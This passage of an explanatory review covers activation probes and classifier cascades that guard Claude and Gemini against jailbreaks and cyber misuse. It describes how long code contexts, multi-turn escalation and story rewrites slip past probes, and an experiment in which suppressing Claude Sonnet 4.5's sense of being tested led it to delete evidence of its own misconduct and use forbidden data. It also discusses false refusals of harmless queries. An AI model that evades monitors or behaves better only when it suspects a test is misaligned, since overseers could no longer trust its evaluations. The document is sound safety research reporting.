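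An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reported a 5.4-fold saving in computation and a 0.036% refusal rate for the cascade of two text classifiers. Their abstract in the conference proceedings gives a 40-fold saving and a 0.05% refusal rate for the cascade with a probe. Both savings are relative to the single exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only a factor of 8 in the 40-fold saving, and the rest came from the cascade itself and from newer, faster classifiers.

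Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would presumably be higher for a cheaper model, since the text classifier would cost the same.

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The system flagged fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, so it includes any real attacks the system caught.

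Anthropic also describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, a reimplementation of the original design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is only about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer. The systems didn't all guard the same model, though, so some of these differences may come from the traffic.

### How much the red-teaming shows

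A flag rate doesn't measure the harmful exchanges that the system missed. The evidence on those comes from roughly 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the system with the probe. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours to find.

This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is based on a single vulnerability, which is weak evidence. If the system with the probe were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade without one, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 48%. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although attackers build on whatever worked before. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments before testing the last two systems.

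Anthropic reports that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, which is correct if "universal" means working on all eight questions. But the paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and the vulnerability that was found worked on at least six.

Nobody in the bounty programme beat the cascade without a probe on all eight questions either. Experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Automated attacks have become much stronger since then. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The figure of 1,700 human hours is therefore a poor guide to how long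 the defence would withstand a well-equipped attacker today.

### Do the probe and the classifier make different errors?

Combining two monitors helps most when they fail on different exchanges. If each missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if their errors were independent, compared with 10% if they always failed together.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the stored red-teaming exchanges by each monitor's score. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less than those from two text classifiers. This alone is weak evidence that the probe complements the Haiku classifier, because random noise in the probe's scores would also reduce agreement. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier blocked substantially more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, which is stronger evidence. The researchers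 chose the weights for the average using the same exchanges they tested on, but equal weights worked almost as well, so this probably matters little.

The reason for the different errors is less clear. Anthropic writes that "the probe appears to see things the external classifier can't". But the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, which is presumably larger than either text classifier, so some of its advantage may come from Sonnet 4's better understanding of the text. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might catch the same attacks, but it would need much more compute. Comparing the probe with such a classifier would help show how much of the advantage comes from the larger model and how much from reading activations.

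### Are internal states harder to fool than outputs?

Anthropic claims that the probe is harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a direct test of this, which would give attackers the same time and feedback against a probe alone and a text classifier alone, with both set to the same false positive rate. On the stored exchanges, the probe did slightly worse than the Haiku classifier and better than the smaller one, but attackers had no chance to adapt those exchanges to the probe. The live red-teaming tested the probe only in combination with the classifier.

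Disguised harmful content probably leaves a trace in the activations, which supports the claim. But an attacker can evade the probe without removing every trace, by keeping one weighted sum below a threshold, and every word of the prompt affects that sum. The 2025 study warned that probes could be weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Jailbreaks can change internal signals. Chua and colleagues found one that made Llama-3.1-8B's activations look harmless while the model read the prompt.

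Someone attacking Claude also can't see the probe's coefficients or its score, which makes it hard to search for a prompt that lowers the score. If the model's weights and the probe were public, an attacker could compute exactly how each change to the prompt affects the score, so results from Claude may not carry over to such a system.

### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came with six probes for detecting cybersecurity misuse, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a cascade modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and a language model combines its own result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation.

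This probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, so it is closer to a topic detector, and the classifier has to distinguish attack from defence. In January, Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their first stage, which looked for jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's topic filter. An auditor can check a topic detector more easily, because people agree more readily on whether a conversation is about hacking than on whether it is harmful.

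On most interfaces, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of ending in a refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate more false positives. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure for Fable 5, Fable 5.1's predecessor: more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, so the fallback rate could have been several percent. That rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because it counts sessions instead of queries and covers other subjects, but Fable 5 users clearly encountered the filters far more often. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August then cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The 0.05% figure therefore reflects one policy and one set of thresholds, and similar systems may block far more.

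Outside testers also examined Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained working exploits in four sessions, but only with help from a second, weaker model. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, extracted useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. Like the January tests, these covered the whole system, so they don't show how many attacks the probe alone would have caught.

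### What an outsider can check

Anyone with access to Claude can measure false positives by sending harmless questions and counting how many are blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with questions from MMLU, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. It also warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results may soon be out of date. Results for one model also may not hold for another, because according to Anthropic (2026), Opus 5.5 has broader chemical and biological filters than Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

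Outsiders can't tell whether the probe or the classifier was mainly responsible for a block, or whether the probe escalated an answer that went through. Researchers can train a probe with the published formula on an open-weight model to test whether the averaging and the weighted loss help there. But the training data, the thresholds, the probe's coefficients and Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't verify the 5.5%, the 0.05% or the disagreement between the monitors that Anthropic reports.

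They also can't confirm that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months without its biological-weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that during development, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. An auditor should therefore ask for logs showing which traffic went through the probe and which version of it was running.

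Outside review with private access is feasible. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including passages withheld from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. However, that section covered automated research, not the classifiers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

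An auditor with that kind of access could test the probe on pairs of exchanges that use the same scientific vocabulary, where only one exchange in each pair is harmful. If both score high, the probe is mostly detecting the subject. The text classifier can correct some of this, but the probe's score makes up 55% of the final sum, so a bias toward science would raise the final scores of harmless scientific exchanges.

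To look for misses, the auditor could run the text classifier on exchanges that the probe did not escalate. Harmful exchanges are so rare that a random sample would have to be enormous, so oversampling exchanges that score just below the threshold would be more efficient. The sample should still include some exchanges with very low scores, because a successful attack on the probe could produce such a score. Anthropic would have to repeat both tests for each new model, because each model needs its own probe.

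## The activation probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini

Users of Google's Gemini models can paste in up to about a million tokens of code, but probes are much easier to train on short prompts. In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes that caught most short attacks could miss nearly all attacks of the same kind when long stretches of harmless code surrounded them. Most of the study is about fixing this failure, mainly by changing how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens.

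### Attacks and ordinary security questions

The probes classify prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash as requests for help with a cyberattack or as harmless. They use only the prompt's activations, taken from a layer in the middle of the model, so they can't detect an answer that turns harmful partway through. The training loss for Claude's probe was designed for detecting such answers.

Attackers and defenders ask for much of the same information. The study counts "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an attack (SQL injection means smuggling commands into a website's database). It counts requests to check code for vulnerabilities, or to explain how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, as harmless. A monitor that only detected the topic of hacking would flag all of these harmless requests, which are known as hard negatives. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled them.

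### What the researchers kept out of training

The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. Kramár and colleagues deliberately left out four kinds of data and used them only for testing:

- harmless coding requests surrounded by public code, averaging over 900,000 tokens
- attacks surrounded by code in a similar way, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code
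- short attacks modified with known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters that an automated search had found
- short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which the study calls adaptive red teaming

The long attacks are a particularly clear test of distribution shift because the harmful request is of a familiar kind and only its context is new. The rewritten attacks needed an extra check because rewriting a request can accidentally make it harmless. A language model compared Gemini's answer to each story with the answer that a Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The rewrite counted as a successful attack only if Gemini's answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

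### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe computes a score s_j for each token j, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest design takes the mean over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ s_j.

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns the weights in training:

score = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q · y_j) and s_j = v · y_j.

Here y_j is the token's activation after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are learned lists of coefficients. The probe can use q to give more weight to tokens that matter for the decision and v to score how harmful each token looks. It has several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their results.

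The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax uses each head's highest token score instead of the average. The probe they selected is a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

A made-up example shows how the designs differ. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −2, that five neighbouring tokens carrying a harmful request score 6 each, and that the probe flags any prompt with an overall score above 0. The harmful request appears in a ten-token prompt and in a thousand-token prompt. A third prompt, also a thousand tokens long, is harmless but contains one stray word, perhaps "exploit" in a code comment, that scores 5. The attention probe gives the five harmful tokens 20 times the weight of the others, and each rolling average covers five tokens.

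| Method | Attack, 10 tokens | Attack, 1,000 tokens | Harmless, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | −1.96 | −1.99 |
| Attention | 5.62 | −1.27 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 6 | 6 | −0.6 |

The mean catches the short attack, because five harmful tokens scoring 6 and five ordinary tokens scoring −2 average (5 × 6 − 5 × 2)/10 = 2. In the long attack, 995 ordinary tokens outweigh the same five harmful ones and bring the mean down to −1.96. Attention weighting also fails on the long attack. It gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, which keeps the average above zero with five ordinary tokens but not with 995. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each harmful token would need about 60,000 times the ordinary weight to bring the average above zero.

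The maximum catches both attacks, but it also flags the harmless prompt because of one word. Longer prompts are more prone to such false alarms because each token adds another chance of one. If each harmless token had a one in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum would flag 0.01% of harmless ten-token prompts, 1% of thousand-token prompts and practically all prompts of 900,000 tokens.

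The rolling average stays low around the stray word because its neighbours score low, but it is high around the attack because the harmful tokens are next to each other. If the stray word's attention weight were also 20 times each neighbour's, however, the average around it would be (20 × 5 − 4 × 2)/24, or about 3.8, and the probe would wrongly flag the prompt.

### Misses and false alarms on the test data

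The results follow the same pattern. All figures are percentages. The last column is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, with the most weight given to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
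| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
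| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 0.2 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 2.21 |

The linear probe that averages its scores missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Both would have seemed fairly good if tested only on short prompts. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones. The 3.03% is probably 7 misses out of 231, because all but one of the table's percentages for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, after rounding. With so few misses, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

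As expected, taking a maximum led to false positives on long prompts. The MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all multi-turn attacks, which start out harmless and escalate over several messages, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

Combining the scores differently solved only the problem of length. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the rewritten ones. These attacks spread out or disguise the harmful request, so they may contain no short passage with high scores. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be impossible.

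The language models in the table read the prompt as text, with instructions to look for cyber misuse. Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the selected probe, but it flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, compared with the probe's 6.71%. According to the study's text, a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but the study's table gives that variant a weighted error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's or Pro's.

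The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and was nearly ten times as likely to flag a legitimate security question. Its score therefore seems to track whether a prompt is about security to some extent, as well as whether the user intends an attack.

### Long training prompts and lucky seeds

When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so a program had to keep moving data in and out during training. Training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts, and the resulting probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

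The trained probe also depends on its random starting coefficients, which are set by a number called the seed. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though for half of the designs the gain was 0.3 points or less. The choice of design mattered far more, as the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the averaging linear probe's.

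The probe selected using the validation data was often not the best one on the test data. For one design, the median seed had a test error of 7.6%, the selected seed 4.5% and the best seed 2.2%. The validation data seem to have consisted of short prompts, and probes that do equally well on those can still differ on unfamiliar prompts, which would explain the gap.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best designs also took a maximum over tokens. AlphaEvolve's final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, but the selected probe beat it 51% of the time when the researchers resampled the seeds, so neither is clearly better. AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to score its candidates, which makes the test on long prompts less independent for its designs.

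### False alarms when attacks are rare

Almost all requests to Gemini are harmless, so even a false positive rate of 0.7% can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Among 10,000 requests, the selected probe would flag about 70 harmless ones, and it would have about a 91% chance of catching the attack if the attack were short. Only about one flag in 77 would be correct, so refusing every flagged request would mostly block harmless users.

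The threshold determines this ratio, and Kramár and colleagues chose it by minimising a weighted average of error rates on the validation data:

Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i.

Each e_i is the error rate on one dataset. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. If a higher threshold lowers false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.6% and raises misses from 8% to 8.5%, the weighted sum changes by −50 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 = −2.5, so the higher threshold is better. If misses rise to 9.5% instead, the sum rises by 2.5, so the lower threshold is better.

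These weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then for every 10,000 requests, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point flags about 100 more harmless requests, while raising the miss rate by ten points misses 0.1 more attacks on average. The formula counts these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, it would count as much as 100,000. Sensible weights therefore depend on how common attacks are and how many harmless users the operator is willing to disturb for each attack it stops.

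The low weight of 2 means that people who work in security bear more of the errors. However, the study's data overview lists no hard negatives for validation, so this weight may have affected only the final comparison, not the threshold.

The researchers first tried a weight of 1 for missed attacks. The design selected with this weight flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, or 21 false alarms per attack at the same assumed attack rate. But it missed 9.96% of long attacks and 69.61% of rewritten ones, so the researchers raised the weight to 5.

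The published weighted errors don't quite match this description. They follow from the individual error rates if misses have a weight of 2, not 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would have a weighted error of 3.1%, and Pro and the selected probe would both have about 4.2%, so Pro would lose nearly all of its lead over the probe.

### Deferring the uncertain cases

An operator can reduce both kinds of error by letting the probe decide only the clear cases. In the cascade for Claude, every high probe score leads to a second check. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

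- at or below τ₁, the prompt counts as harmless
- between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides
- at or above τ₂, the prompt counts as an attack

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 3, a prompt that scores −4 goes through, one that scores 5 counts as an attack, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model.

To find good thresholds, the researchers sort the prompts by probe score and start with all of them assigned to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, classifying the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. Each reassigned prompt saves one call to the language model and changes the total error by the probe's error minus the language model's error on that prompt. This change can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. At each step, the procedure reassigns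 prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved.

Deferring about 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. (An appendix gives the share as about 3% for what seems to be the same setting.) A cascade of the two could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings the researchers compared. They also found the best settings by trying many thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the improvement look a little larger than it is. The evidence that deferral saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer errors than Flash.

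The share of cases deferred would also differ in real use. The test data contain many attacks and lookalikes, the prompts most likely to get middling scores, while real traffic is mostly unrelated to security.

### Why averaging worked for high-stakes conversations

In an earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ranked the designs in almost the opposite order. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems, and compared six ways of combining token scores. Attention, the plain mean and an average weighted by the scores did best. The maximum and the maximum of rolling averages did worse on most of the test data. The study introduced the rolling-average method for probes, and Kramár and colleagues later adapted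 it.

The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The word "bleeding" may come from a patient or from a novelist, and only the rest of the text shows which. But a request for a cyberattack can fit in one sentence, and it is no less harmful when surrounded by a million tokens of code. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that attention probes did very well on public datasets where the training and test texts were of the same kind. The best way to combine scores therefore depends on whether the property being detected belongs to a passage or to the whole text, and on how much the texts in use will differ from the training texts.

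The high-stakes probes also had trouble with harmful requests inside harmless text. A request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by instructions for harassing people in the street, got a lower score than the harmful part alone would suggest. The attention probe also made errors because of single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". These errors suggest that the probe partly detects vocabulary that usually accompanies high stakes, even though the researchers had removed training examples whose labels could be guessed from particular words.

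On average, a random high-stakes text scored higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

They also deferred uncertain cases to a language model, choosing those with probe scores closest to the median. This made sense for their test data because half of it was high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. It would fail for cyberattack requests to Gemini. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the median request is harmless, and the language model would review prompts that nobody had reason to suspect. Two fixed thresholds avoid this problem.

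McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on texts written by GPT-4o. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the kind of data they tested on noticeably improved the results, and with more examples the probes outperformed their best prompted language model. An operator could therefore reduce the mismatch between training data and real traffic by labelling a little of that traffic. However, half of the added examples were high-stakes, and examples of real cyberattacks are much harder to collect.

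### The deployed probes since January 2026

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google now uses against cyber misuse in its public Gemini products. Google doesn't appear to have published which design it deployed, where it set the thresholds or how often the probes flag real traffic.

Google's safety documents describe the safeguards only in general terms. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the level that Google considers critical, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) puts Gemini 3.5 Flash below the critical level too, and doesn't mention probes. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced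 stronger safeguards that make Gemini 3.6 Flash "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks". These could include better probes, other classifiers or further training of the model itself.

Each new Gemini model also creates a distribution shift for the probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor is tied to the version of the model it was trained on. Even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly after an update, its threshold can be wrong. For example, if every score rises by 1, attacks still score higher than harmless prompts, but a harmless prompt that used to score −0.5 now scores 0.5 and crosses a threshold of 0. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a study in which probes were reused unchanged on distilled versions of their models and flagged more harmless prompts that sounded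 harmful. It also describes another study's remedy of recalibrating the threshold on harmless prompts at every release.

Other developers have continued to work on long inputs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe keeps a small list of numbers as a memory and updates it at every token, instead of using an average or a maximum, so earlier messages can affect each score. They trained it on long agent sessions (half had more than about 18,600 tokens) and labelled each request or action separately so that the probe could learn where in a session the harm occurs.

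Alfano and colleagues then tested their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were up to about a million tokens long. It flagged 0.56% of the sessions, while an attention probe similar to the ones in the Gemini study flagged 1.62%. Both probes and language models still became worse at detecting harmful passages as the preceding text got longer. They caution that length may not be the only cause, because the longer sessions also had different content, and only 29 of them reached 128,000 tokens.

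An auditor with access to Gemini's probes could repeat the most revealing test in the January study by taking attacks that a probe catches, surrounding each with increasing amounts of harmless code, and plotting the share missed against prompt length. Doing the same with harmless requests would show whether false alarms also rise. The auditor should also vary the position of the request and use intermediate lengths, because the study tested only short and extremely long prompts. Without access to the probe's scores, an outsider can see only whether Gemini refuses, and a refusal may come from the model's own training even when the probe has missed the attack.

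## Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the model's sense of being tested

Anthropic and Google's probes only read activations. In 2025 Anthropic also altered a model's activations to find out how far it could trust its safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in situations that tempted it to do harm, but it often remarked that they looked like tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, describes how researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this suspicion and ran the tests again. As far as Anthropic knows, nobody had examined a frontier model's internals in this way before the model was released.

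### Why a recognised test is weaker evidence

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Developers test models to predict how they will behave in real use, and a good score is less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Suppose a model would act harmfully in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80 of 100 test scenarios, it will act harmfully in about 2 of the other 20, and the developer will measure a rate of 2% instead of 10%. The developer could discard the runs in which the model mentions being tested. But if the model mentions it in only 40 of the 80, 60 runs remain, and the measured rate rises only to 3.3%, because the model recognised the test in 40 of those 60 without mentioning it.

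Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low deception rates. One counterargument is that some tests look just like ordinary use, so the model can't have recognised them all. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* objected that a scheming model would do best to misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour in those tests isn't strong evidence either.

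### Finding the signals

As training progressed, Sonnet 4.5's outputs more often mentioned that it was being tested. To see what had changed internally, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features whose activity increased most on tests of misaligned behaviour related to fake or artificial content. The researchers selected four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

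On one set of tests, the researchers measured only the activations on the prompt, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about testing. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned formatting.

None of these labels means "this is a test". Language models wrote many of the test scenarios, so a feature for machine-generated text could be active simply because the text is machine-generated, whether or not the model represents the scenario as a test.

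The researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by exaggerating the differences in their scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score).

If the old model gives a token a score of 1 and the new model gives it 3, the amplified score at α = 1 is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. The amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier. In one case it identified a test that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, which suggests that the model can represent that it is being tested without saying so.

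The UK AI Security Institute found that, compared with earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked. Anthropic concludes that the ability may have existed from early on and that training made it more salient.

### Suppression and its effects

The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were autoencoder features, including the original four and others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the second described it as simply having a conversation with a user.

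The researchers steered the model away from one of these vectors at every token. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for a large effect without badly degrading the text, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. As a control, they did the same with ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations that give an AI agent a chance to misbehave. In one, the agent could delete evidence of its own misconduct while the company's logging was off.

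| Test | Remarked on being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing much less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and some did not change it. The random features reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research-sabotage scenarios.

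The researchers also tried suppression, at a lower strength, in longer conversations run by an auditing model. Suppressing two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used the data and acknowledged violating the policy. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

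### Did the good scores depend on suspicion?

If the model misbehaves more when its sense of being tested is suppressed, that sense may have contributed to its good scores. But steering could also have damaged the model, which might make it misbehave for unrelated reasons.

The random features make this less likely. Ten features on 100 prompts each give about 1,000 runs, so if such disturbances caused misaligned actions even 1% of the time, the researchers should have seen about ten cases. Still, ten features are a small sample. If one feature in ten had this effect, a random choice of ten would miss all of them 35% of the time. The random features also matched the autoencoder vectors in length but not the four vectors from pairs of prompts, so some of those four may have pushed the model harder than any control did.

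Removing garbled transcripts doesn't catch subtler damage from steering. In the honeypot about evidence of misconduct, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, although unsteered models usually reason aloud before misbehaving in such tests. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have somewhat impaired the model's reasoning.

Steering may also have reduced the model's caution along with its suspicion of being tested. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and a model that is less sensitive to fraud could behave worse even if it never suspected a test. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics. The steered model also still recognised the violation in the case of the forbidden data, although this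 is only one transcript.

Another possibility is that awareness of being tested improves behaviour only when the model states it. The file-deletion honeypot is some evidence against this, because suppression changed the model's behaviour there even though the unsteered model had not mentioned a test when it refused to delete the files.

Anthropic also checked whether the signals predict misaligned answers without any steering. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from the early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version remarked on testing in too many of its answers. Among the answers with no such remark, the four original features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. The prediction was even weaker when the researchers measured the features only on the prompts. The signals therefore seem to explain only a small part of why the model behaved well in one run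 and badly in another.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered open-weight Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards evaluation awareness on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, and a judge found more remarks about testing. At the highest steering strength, the judge's average score rose by about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 reasoning model but only 0.2 for the 32-billion one. This is evidence that such directions are linked to what models say about testing, but it doesn't show a link to misbehaviour.

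The 8–9% rate is the highest result from 14 vectors on one set of tests, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. It could be too high if steering damaged the model, or too low if suppression was incomplete. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the model may have learned the right response to that kind of exercise, and suppression may have made it worse at recognizing one.

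Suppression had a larger effect on the early version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on these signals. The evidence fits Anthropic's conclusion that evaluation awareness accounts for some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

### Nanda's case for pragmatic interpretability

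Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment to explain why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had changed its approach. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer models almost completely. It now starts from a concrete safety problem, such as making a model believe it isn't in a test, and measures whether a method helps. Nanda was struck that a method as simple as subtracting the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts had worked.

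Anthropic's results only partly support this description. Autoencoder features helped the researchers decide what to investigate, and one of them was among the two most effective vectors in the longer conversations. But the results fit another of Nanda's observations, that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, while simpler methods usually work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

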